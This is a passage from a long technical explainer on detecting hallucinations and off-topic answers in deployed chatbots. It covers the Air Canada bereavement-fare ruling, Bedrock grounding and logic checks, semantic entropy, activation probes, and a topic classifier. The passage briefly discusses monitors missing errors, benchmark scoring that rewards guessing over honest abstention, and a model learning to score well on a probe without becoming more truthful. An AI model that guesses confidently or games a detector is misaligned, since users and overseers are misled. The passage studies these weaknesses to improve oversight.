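A grounding check would have to catch errors like the one behind Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada over a ticket. In November 2022, Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the policy doesn't cover requests made after travel.

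Moffatt paid $1,640 for two flights, applied for the reduction and didn't get it. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

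Suppose a grounding check had compared the chatbot's answer with the airline's page. The table splits the answer into four claims. The scores are invented, and they assume that the page describes the fares but gives no 90-day deadline and doesn't name the form. (The decision quotes only part of the page.)

| Claim | Invented support score | Relation to the page |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | 0.98 | Supported |
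| Customers can apply after they have travelled | 0.04 | Contradicted |
| The deadline is 90 days after the airline issues the ticket | 0.15 | Absent |
| Customers apply with the Ticket Refund Application form | 0.35 | Absent |

The result depends on how the check combines the claims' scores. The answer gets 0.04 if the check uses the lowest score and 0.38 if it uses the average, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks it either way. But if the chatbot had also made ten correct statements about fares, each scoring 0.98, the average would be 0.81 and the false claim would get through. Using the lowest score avoids this problem but blocks a long, good answer for one unsupported detail. Operators can't tell from Amazon's documentation which method Bedrock uses, if either.

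The false claim is also worded much like the page. Both are about bereavement requests and completed travel, and they differ mainly in whether the policy applies. A detector that relied on shared keywords could score the claim as supported.

The decision does not establish whether any filter was running. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which may not have been a language model. The chatbot might have invented the rule or repeated outdated text the airline had given it. A grounding check could have stopped an invented rule, but it would have let through an outdated one if it used that text as its source.

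### Misses and false alarms

A grounding check can't correct errors in its sources. If an operator supplies an outdated staff handbook, outdated answers based on it get high scores. Contradictory documents cause a similar problem. Bedrock evaluates all the source texts in a request together, so if they include both last year's fare rules and this year's, an answer based on either has some support.

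Failed retrieval can cause the check to flag a true answer or pass a wrong one. Suppose a customer asks about bereavement fares and the search returns only the general refund policy. If the model knows the correct rule from its training and states it, the check flags a true answer. If the model applies the general policy to bereavement fares, the check may pass the wrong answer because it closely follows the retrieved text. Better detection wouldn't fix either case, so an operator who sees many flagged answers should first look at what the search returns.

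Some correct claims can only be supported by combining passages. One passage might limit the fare to deaths in the immediate family, and another might define immediate family to include grandparents. Only together do they show that a grandmother's death qualifies, so a detector that compares each claim with its best-matching passage would flag the claim. Correct arithmetic can also score poorly. If the source lists an account at $10 a month, "$120 a year" is correct but doesn't appear in the source, and Bedrock's Classic tier lowers the score even for reasonable inferences.

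A grounding check also flags true statements that come from outside the source, such as the fact that Toronto is in Ontario. Whether this is a mistake depends on the operator. A bank may want its assistant to add nothing to the approved text, while a travel company might welcome the extra information. Methods that need no source, such as semantic entropy, avoid this false alarm.

### Repairing a flagged answer

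Bedrock's grounding check either blocks a whole answer or lets it through unchanged. If one sentence in ten is wrong, blocking the answer also discards the nine correct ones, so some developers repair the answer instead. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair answers on RAGTruth. Their detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and their claim checker gave 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those flagged answers a support score below 0.5.

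The first method deleted every such claim. The second tried to replace each claim with the closest matching text from the source, and the third had a smaller language model rewrite it. A replacement had to pass a further check for names, dates and numbers missing from the source. If no replacement passed, the system deleted the claim.

One answer stated that a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement sometimes made serious errors. In a restaurant description, it replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint about the menu.

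Three language models judged the results. The table shows the share of answers in which each judge found unsupported content.

| | Original | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

Deletion reduced judged hallucination the most. Rewriting kept the most content, retaining 80% of the text compared with 64% for deletion. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but the size of the effect varied widely between them. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge and by 4 with Gemma.

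Qwen's figures are the least trustworthy because the same model was also used to choose which claims to repair, so the test is circular. The other judges aren't reliable either. Human annotators found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers, but Llama's verdicts matched theirs on only 22% of these and Gemma's on 2%.

The repairs changed 83.5% of those 176 answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it changed. The claim checker caught 86% of the claims that annotators marked as unsupported, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Some of the other 60% may be unsupported claims that the annotators missed, but it is more likely that the system often deleted good sentences.

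The scores don't penalise deletion. A system that deleted everything would leave no unsupported content, and Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were still useful. They decline to recommend any of the three methods until people have compared the results.

In a real service, an even larger share of the repairs would be unnecessary. The detector that selected the 916 answers caught 78.5% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so 81% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. If only 5% of a service's answers were unsupported and these error rates stayed the same, only 29% of the answers sent for repair would need it. Deletion is a risky default in those conditions. Showing the answer with the doubtful claims marked, as CNOE's design for Slack does, at least lets users judge for themselves.

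### Checking answers with logic

Amazon also sells stricter Automated Reasoning checks for services that apply fixed rules, such as those on who qualifies for a mortgage or a refund. These checks, which became generally available in August 2025, translate the operator's policy into formal logic and test answers against it. *VERAFI* (2025), a study of AI systems for finance, traces the method to work by Bayless and colleagues on turning ordinary language into logical rules.

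The operator uploads a document, and Bedrock converts it into variables and rules that connect them. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) uses a mortgage policy as its example, with variables such as credit score and down payment. The operator can inspect the rules, correct them and test them on sample answers.

When a user asks something, language models translate the question and the answer into premises, which set the conditions, and claims, which the system has to check. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example "When the traffic light turns green, you must go", where the green light is the premise. The system then returns one of three main verdicts:

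- Valid: given the rules and premises, the claim must be true.
- Invalid: given the rules and premises, the claim can't be true.
- Satisfiable: the claim could be true or false, depending on facts that the conversation doesn't settle.

Air Canada's rule would need two variables, T for "the customer has already travelled" and E for "the customer can claim the reduced fare". The rule is:

if T is true, then E is false

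The chatbot's answer has T as its premise and E as its claim. The rule doesn't allow both to be true, so the verdict is "invalid". The answer "You can claim the reduced fare", with no mention of travel, would be "satisfiable", because the rule doesn't apply to customers who haven't flown yet. The operator can learn from this second verdict that the assistant should have asked another question. Amazon and the consultancy PwC built a system for power companies that rewrites the answer after either verdict.

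Unlike the grounding score, the verdict comes with a reason, since the system can identify the rule that the answer broke. The verdict also follows with certainty from the rules and premises. But language models write those rules and premises, and the models can make mistakes. If the model translates "already travelled" as "already booked", T has no value and the verdict changes from invalid to satisfiable. An operator who blocks only invalid answers would then let the false answer through.

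Some translation mistakes don't change the verdict in a test. If Bedrock turned the airline's rule into "E is always false", so that nobody could ever claim the fare, the chatbot's answer would still be invalid and the test would pass. The operator would discover the mistake only when the filter blocked correct answers to customers who hadn't flown. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, mentions research on detecting this kind of error. To find it, an operator has to test each rule with cases that satisfy it and cases that don't, here a customer who hasn't travelled and one who has.

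*FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to verify the translation itself. It works out the possible meanings of a sentence and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to at least one of them. When it can't decide, it abstains. This guarantee assumes that every derived meaning is an acceptable reading of the sentence.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks. Its announcements don't describe the test behind this figure, and nobody outside the company appears to have published one. The wording also varies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which could mean that the system recognises 99% of correct answers. It would then wrongly flag 1% of correct answers, and the share of wrong answers it misses would be unknown. If the figure instead covers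 all answers, it depends on how many of them are wrong, since a filter that approved everything would be 99% accurate in a service where 1% of answers are wrong.

Amazon's claim of "provable assurance" therefore applies only to the logic, not to the whole check. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges part of this, noting that the quality of the results depends on how well the operator has defined the policy. An airline with a few dozen clear fare rules could reasonably write and test them all. An assistant that summarises news or medical notes has no such list of rules to translate, so its operator has to rely on a grounding score.

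## Semantic entropy, which looks for invented facts without a source

Amazon's grounding check compares an answer with documents, but operators have no documents for many of the questions people ask chatbots. Semantic entropy is a way to look for invented facts using only the model. Software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Large differences suggest that the model is guessing, because guesses often vary, while a model that has learned a fact usually repeats it.

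In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for errors they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used to pick each token. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, ending in "C", and sometimes a wrong one, ending in "D".

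### From ten answers to one score

The software first samples several answers, usually ten. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. "She was born in May 1950" entails "She was born in 1950", but not the other way round, so these go into separate groups. The score is the entropy of the groups:

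H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the score is:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten answers score 0 if they all have the same meaning, however they are worded, and a maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if each has a different meaning. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, so 0.90 becomes 0.39.

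Farquhar's main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The simpler version above, which only counts answers, performed about as well and also works when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

The score applies to the question, so it doesn't identify which of the ten answers is wrong. An operator can respond to a high score by having the system decline to answer, warn the user or search for a source.

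The grouping can also cause false alarms. In one of Farquhar's examples, some answers said that a British television service had launched on 1 October 1998, and others said only "1998". The software put them in separate groups and flagged the question, although the answers agreed.

### Ten identical wrong answers

The method's main weakness is that ten identical wrong answers also score 0. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover such errors or systematic mistakes in reasoning.

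Sampling more answers helps only if the model's answers vary at least slightly. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Ten samples will all contain that answer in 35% of cases, and thirty samples in only 4%. But if it gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, thirty samples will still all contain it in 97% of cases.

Other self-consistency checks have the same weakness. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares an answer with further samples from the same model. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a more recent system, counts how often the answer's words, or words with very similar meanings, appear in the samples. Only rare words look suspicious, so this check would miss an invented surname that the model repeated in every sample. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that such checks have difficulty detecting subtle factual errors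 and depend heavily on how the samples are drawn.

Semantic entropy can also miss errors when it is computed for one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across those three groups. If all 25 samples contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if they all supported it. An operator using this version should also check which group the samples fall into.

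### Results in 2024 and on later models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. The classifier did even worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

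The team also tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. Regenerating whole paragraphs would not have worked, because a new version might discuss the person's family instead of their career. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

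Later results depend heavily on the task. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B and reported an AUROC of 0.91 on short trivia questions, 0.72 on long factual answers and 0.65 on long medical answers. A long answer contains many claims, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others.

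Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, about the same as guessing. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, which are the errors semantic entropy is least able to catch. The paper is also a single-author preprint that tests fairly small models at reduced numerical precision. Its result is good evidence of the method's known weakness on such errors, but a poor estimate of how it performs on ordinary questions.

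Semantic entropy can catch some mistakes in reasoning, because a model that makes a different mistake in each attempt gives different final answers. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 98% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, to faulty reasoning rather than false facts. On problems of this type, Obeso's team measured an AUROC of 0.85 for semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B.

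These experiments used open models much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so they don't show how often the newest models repeat the same wrong answer.

For languages other than English, the operator may also need another way to group answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces the entailment test with a multilingual model that measures how similar two answers are. Native speakers helped choose the similarity threshold.

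### What repeated sampling costs

A service that draws ten samples for each answer it shows generates eleven answers in total. It also has to compare the samples, which Farquhar's software does by checking each new one for entailment, in both directions, against one member of every existing group. Ten identical samples need 18 checks, while ten different ones need up to 90. The team used GPT-3.5 for these checks.

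Long answers require even more computation. The biographies contained about seven claims each. If software wrote three questions per claim and the model answered each one three times, a biography would need about 63 extra answers. A server can generate them at the same time, which reduces the delay but not the computation.

Entropy over single tokens takes much less compute than semantic entropy because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. But it can be high when the only uncertainty is between two ways to say the same thing. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations on a single answer, and Obeso and colleagues report that the probes are somewhat less accurate than sampling.

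### Probes that flag names and dates

Obeso and colleagues trained activation probes to detect invented facts directly, while the model is still writing. Their probes look for false entities, such as names, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

To get training data, the team asked models more than 20,000 questions designed to produce detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

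The simplest probe reads the main model's activations near its last layer. It uses the same kind of weighted sum as the Grounding Probe, but gives a probability for each token instead of one for the whole answer. Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". The team therefore trained the probe partly on the highest token score in each entity, so that one high score was enough to flag a false entity, while every token in a true one had to score low.

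A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. The adapters can change what the model writes, so the training penalises changes to its output. One version had an AUROC of 0.89 with Llama-3.1-8B and left the quality of the model's answers almost unchanged.

The table shows the AUROC of each method on answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with LoRA |
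|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes performed well on medicine and mathematics tests that weren't part of their training. A probe trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but a probe trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long ones.

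At a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false entities in Llama-3.3-70B's long factual answers. If 5% of entities were false, just over a quarter of its flags would be correct. At that rate, an answer with 60 correct names and dates would get about six wrong flags, so it would be impractical for an operator to block every flagged answer.

The labels are also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged entities, so some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. The probes can also miss a false connection between two real entities, such as the wrong author for a real book.

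The probes also work on text from other models. When the team ran one model's answers through a second model and used the second model's probe, the AUROC was usually within 0.04 of the result on the second model's own answers. This takes extra computation because the second model has to process the text. An operator who wants to check answers during generation still has to train a probe for the main model, as Anthropic does for Claude, but can reuse labelled answers from another model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when the team trained it on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when they trained it on Mistral's own.

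None of these experiments involved a deployed product. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues considered their probes too unreliable for production. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a "safety gate" in clinical work, but this is a proposal, and the paper cites Farquhar's experiments rather than a hospital that uses the method. A company could run either kind of check without announcing it.

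### Why models guess

An operator would have fewer invented facts to filter if the model answered "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of deciding whether a given statement is true. For a test made up of half true statements and half random errors, they prove that:

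error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − correct answers / possible wrong answers − δ

δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after pretraining. Suppose a model is asked for birthdays and misclassifies 10% of statements about them. Each question has two acceptable answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The model must then give wrong dates at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ.

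Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument, which didn't cover questions or the option to say "I don't know".

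Kalai and colleagues' theory allows for a system that never hallucinates, such as one that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Under the theory, though, such a system can't also have the calibrated probabilities that pretraining produces.

The second part of the argument is that later training doesn't remove the problem because of how most tests are scored. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

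Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. The first is cautious: it gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 30. The second gives the same 70 answers but guesses on the remaining 30 and gets six right. It scores higher, 66 to 60, although it makes 34 errors instead of 10.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

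p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, the penalty for each error is three points. (The paper gives two, which doesn't fit its formula.) The cautious model would then score 30 and the guesser −36.

### Doubts about the guessing argument

The inequality is a mathematical result about pretrained models, but the claim about later training is an inference from how benchmarks are scored. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. Developers also choose their own training rewards, so a benchmark that rewards guessing affects a model only to the extent that they train it to score well on that benchmark. It is plausible that they do, given how widely they advertise such scores, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

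A second difficulty is that a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of its own confidence to abstain at the right times. A penalty for errors doesn't discourage a wrong answer if the model's confidence in it is 99%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that pretraining makes models well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but that reinforcement learning can break this calibration. If so, the scoring rule would have to be combined with training that restores it.

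The right penalty also depends on the use. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in seconds may want the model's best guess, while a patient asking about a dose probably doesn't. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties based on real harm would be impractical, so they want each question to state its own threshold.

### How to read a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions the model declined to answer. Obeso and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and that fewer than 30% of its attempts were correct. A developer could therefore report a hallucination rate above 70% of attempted questions or above about 56% of all questions.

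When the team used a probe to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, errors didn't fall meaningfully until the model had also lost about half of its correct answers. Under the usual scoring, that loss would halve the model's score, even if the probe had stopped nearly every wrong answer.

Test conditions also affect the rate. A model with web search can look up facts instead of relying on its training. When Obeso and colleagues prompted models for long factual answers, they asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, which gave the models more chances to invent something than a typical question would. Rates are not comparable between tests with different rules on searching, abstaining or detail.

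### Whether preference training hides uncertainty

Preference training makes a model more likely to write the kind of answer that people or other models preferred in comparisons. Liu argues that it also makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, which would weaken semantic entropy. When the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B answered each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times, all ten answers fell into one group for 1% of the questions, compared with 28.5% for the version with later training.

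The effect varied widely between models, with corresponding figures of 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1% for Mistral-7B. Liu also followed two models through their stages of training. For Zephyr, the share rose from 0% to 1.5% after training on example answers and to 4% after preference training. For Tulu-3, it reached only 0.5%. The details of the training therefore seem to matter more than whether a developer uses preference training.

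For these figures, however, Liu grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring letters, without testing their meaning. This method would probably put "She was born in 1962" and "She was born in 1967" together, although semantic entropy would separate them. Some of the increase may therefore reflect only more uniform wording in trained models. Liu did get similarly weak detection with a proper entailment test, but only on TruthfulQA.

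More uniform answers don't always make semantic entropy less useful. If a model becomes more consistent on questions it gets right, the method raises fewer false alarms. It misses more errors only if the wrong answers also become consistent. Farquhar's and Obeso's teams both tested models trained to follow instructions, and semantic entropy still worked fairly well on short questions. The evidence suggests that some kinds of training weaken the method, but it doesn't suggest that preference training generally makes it useless.

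### What abstention training leaves behind

Training a model to say "I don't know" would probably remove the errors that semantic entropy catches best. Suppose a model answers 300 questions wrongly. On 200 of them it is uncertain and its answers vary, and on the other 100 it always gives the same wrong answer. A detector that catches 90% of the varying errors and 10% of the consistent ones catches 190 of the 300, or 63%.

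Suppose abstention training then removes 80% of the varying errors and none of the consistent ones. The model now gives 140 wrong answers, and the detector catches 46 of them (33%) and misses 94. The detector has become much less useful, and users see only slightly fewer errors than before. These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments above measured the effect. An operator could measure it by running the same detector before and after abstention training and having people label the remaining errors.

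Abstentions also complicate the score. If five of ten sampled answers are "I don't know" and the other five give the same correct answer, semantic entropy is 0.69, and a low threshold would flag the question. The operator has to decide whether to count abstentions as a separate group, treat them as a warning or ignore them.

A probe trained on labelled errors may work better, because it doesn't depend on differences between samples. But if the model's activations are the same for a false belief as for a true one, a probe can't detect the error either.

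### A hallucination probe as a training reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own mistakes. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

One probe found factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimated whether each claim was invented. When it flagged a claim, the software prompted the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the training reward. The reward also fell if the model wrote unclearly or strayed from the subject.

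The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. For every 100 false claims the original model made, training alone prevented 10. Inserting each correction into the answer while the model was still writing prevented another 35, apparently by making the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections and retractions themselves removed 13 more, leaving 42.

The probes and corrections therefore contributed much more than the change in the model itself. When the team kept the corrections out of the answer while the model was writing, the reduction fell to 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when it used the same probes and its corrections went into the answer. The 58% result also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction, and the probes helped choose among them.

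In the complete system, the probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims, and 85% of their flags were correct. Of the claims the probes caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly.

Rewarding the model for avoiding flagged claims barely changed how many factual claims it made. It averaged 63.4 per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1. The reward could have taught the model to say less, much as Alibaba's safety-only reward taught Qwen3-4B to refuse nearly everything. Most general abilities also stayed about the same, although accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

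The team spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. But Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes and judged the final results, so the test is partly circular. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this problem.

A model can also learn to score well on a probe without becoming more truthful. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues calculated the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections using activations from either model.

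This is encouraging, but it does not fully test training against a hallucination detector. The reward came from the probes that scored corrections, and the team never trained the model directly against the probe that flagged false claims. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say further training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

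## Singapore's off-topic guardrail, which keeps an assistant to its task

Grounding checks and semantic entropy look for unsupported or false answers. An operator may also want to stop answers that are true and harmless but unrelated to the assistant's job. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare policy chatbot that also writes Python code when a user asks for it. In 2024, a team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) built a small classifier to stop such answers and released it to the public.

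Free programming help costs the operator money, but advice the operator has no authority to give is a bigger risk. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant that should only explain how to use a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a correct answer could break regulations or professional rules.

GovTech's filter is an input check. It evaluates the user's request but not the answer, so the operator needs another check to catch an answer that strays from an acceptable question.

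### Learning from invented requests

Before launch, an operator has no real requests to train a filter on, so Chua's team had a language model write them. The team first defined an off-topic request as one that is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt", which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The team also listed difficult cases, such as very short, vague or multilingual requests.

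GPT-4o then wrote system prompts for many kinds of assistant, with on-topic and off-topic requests for each. Random seed words and different sampling settings made the examples more varied. This produced more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a request, about half of them off-topic. The experiments used only a small part of this data. The paper puts both the training set and the held-out test set at about 17,000 pairs.

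Finally, the team trained classifiers on the pairs. Because every pair includes a system prompt, a classifier can learn to compare a request with whatever instructions it receives, so an operator can use it for a new assistant without retraining.

### Reading the two texts separately or together

The team built two classifiers. One, a bi-encoder, starts from a model with 33 million parameters that turns a text into lists of numbers representing its meaning. It encodes the system prompt and the request separately. Extra trained layers compare the two encodings and calculate the probability that the request is off-topic. The system prompt rarely changes, so an operator could store its encoding and reuse it.

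The cross-encoder joins the instructions and the request into one input, so it can use the instructions to interpret each word of the request from the start. According to Chua and colleagues, it is usually more accurate on short texts, while the bi-encoder handles long system prompts better.

A simpler method needs no training. It encodes both texts as lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

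similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. But a request can resemble the assistant's instructions and still fall outside its task, as "Write a poem about hospital subsidies" does for a healthcare policy assistant. A relevant question, such as "Do I have to pay for my son's braces?", may share hardly any words with the instructions.

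The table shows the results on the generated test set.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 0.99 | 97% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse, with no filter | – | 95% |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.90 | 75% |
| Cross-encoder without the training | 0.73 | 68% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 59% |

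The cosine method's threshold was badly placed. At that setting, 97% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 42% of the off-topic requests.

The gap in precision between GPT-4o mini (95%) and the cross-encoder (99%) would be much wider in a service that gets few off-topic requests. Half of the test set is off-topic, so these figures imply false positive rates of about 5% and 1%. If only 5% of a service's requests were off-topic, about half of GPT-4o mini's flags would be wrong, compared with about one in six of the cross-encoder's.

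Both classifiers are also fast, each taking about 0.03 seconds per request on an Nvidia T4, a fairly modest chip. GovTech has used the filter internally since September 2024, usually with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, but the paper gives no error rates from that use.

### Tests on other data

The cross-encoder caught 94% of the off-topic requests in 29,635 pairs written by a different model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the bi-encoder caught 90%. The team also took harmful requests from public collections and paired them with random system prompts, reasoning that a request for a weapon, for example, is off-topic for a tax assistant. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the HarmBench requests and 97% of the TrustLLM requests, while the cross-encoder flagged 83% and 78%.

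These figures don't measure false positives, because the two collections contain mostly harmful requests. JailbreakBench also includes harmless requests, and on it the bi-encoder had an AUROC of 0.92 and the cross-encoder 0.80. But a harmless request is also off-topic for most randomly chosen assistants. If the team paired those requests at random too, a perfect topic filter would flag harmful and harmless requests alike. The classifiers may therefore have been reacting partly to the tone or wording of harmful requests.

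A topic filter also can't replace a safety filter, because a dangerous request can be on-topic. For example, a question about lethal doses is on-topic for a pharmacy's assistant.

### When an acceptable question gets an off-topic answer

Suppose a bank allows its assistant to explain fees but not to give investment advice. The table shows four exchanges and how three checks should judge each one.

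| Question | Answer | Is the question on-topic? | Does the answer fit the question? | Is the answer within the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a transfer abroad cost? | 1% of the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does a transfer abroad cost? | The account costs $10 a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| What does a transfer abroad cost? | 1%, and now is a good time to invest in euros | Yes | Mostly | No |
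| How do I make lentil soup? | A good recipe | No | Yes | No |

GovTech's filter makes only the first judgement, so it would let the investment advice through. Amazon Bedrock makes the second using a relevance score, which accompanies its grounding score. In AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), a user asks about transaction charges on a bank account and the model replies with the monthly fee. The source supports the answer, but Bedrock blocks it because its relevance score is below the threshold of 0.5.

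The relevance score compares the answer with the user's question, not the operator's task, so the soup recipe should get a high score. The investment advice would probably pass too, because Bedrock processes answers in chunks and, according to AWS, counts the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is. When the service streams its answers, the user may read an irrelevant answer in full before Bedrock marks it.

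For the third judgement, a Bedrock customer can define a "denied topic" with a name, a description and a few sample questions, then apply it to requests, answers or both. AWS's example is personalised financial advice, which would cover the tip about euros. But the operator has to think of each topic in advance, and most banks would probably miss unrelated ones such as soup.

Another method is to compare the answer with the operator's documents. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) calculates the average cosine similarity between the question and the passages its search returned, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. It then compares the answer with the passages in the same way and rejects it if the average is below 0.5. This should block an off-topic answer such as a recipe, but an unauthorised or false statement about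 trains could still resemble the passages closely enough to pass.

### "Yes, the second one"

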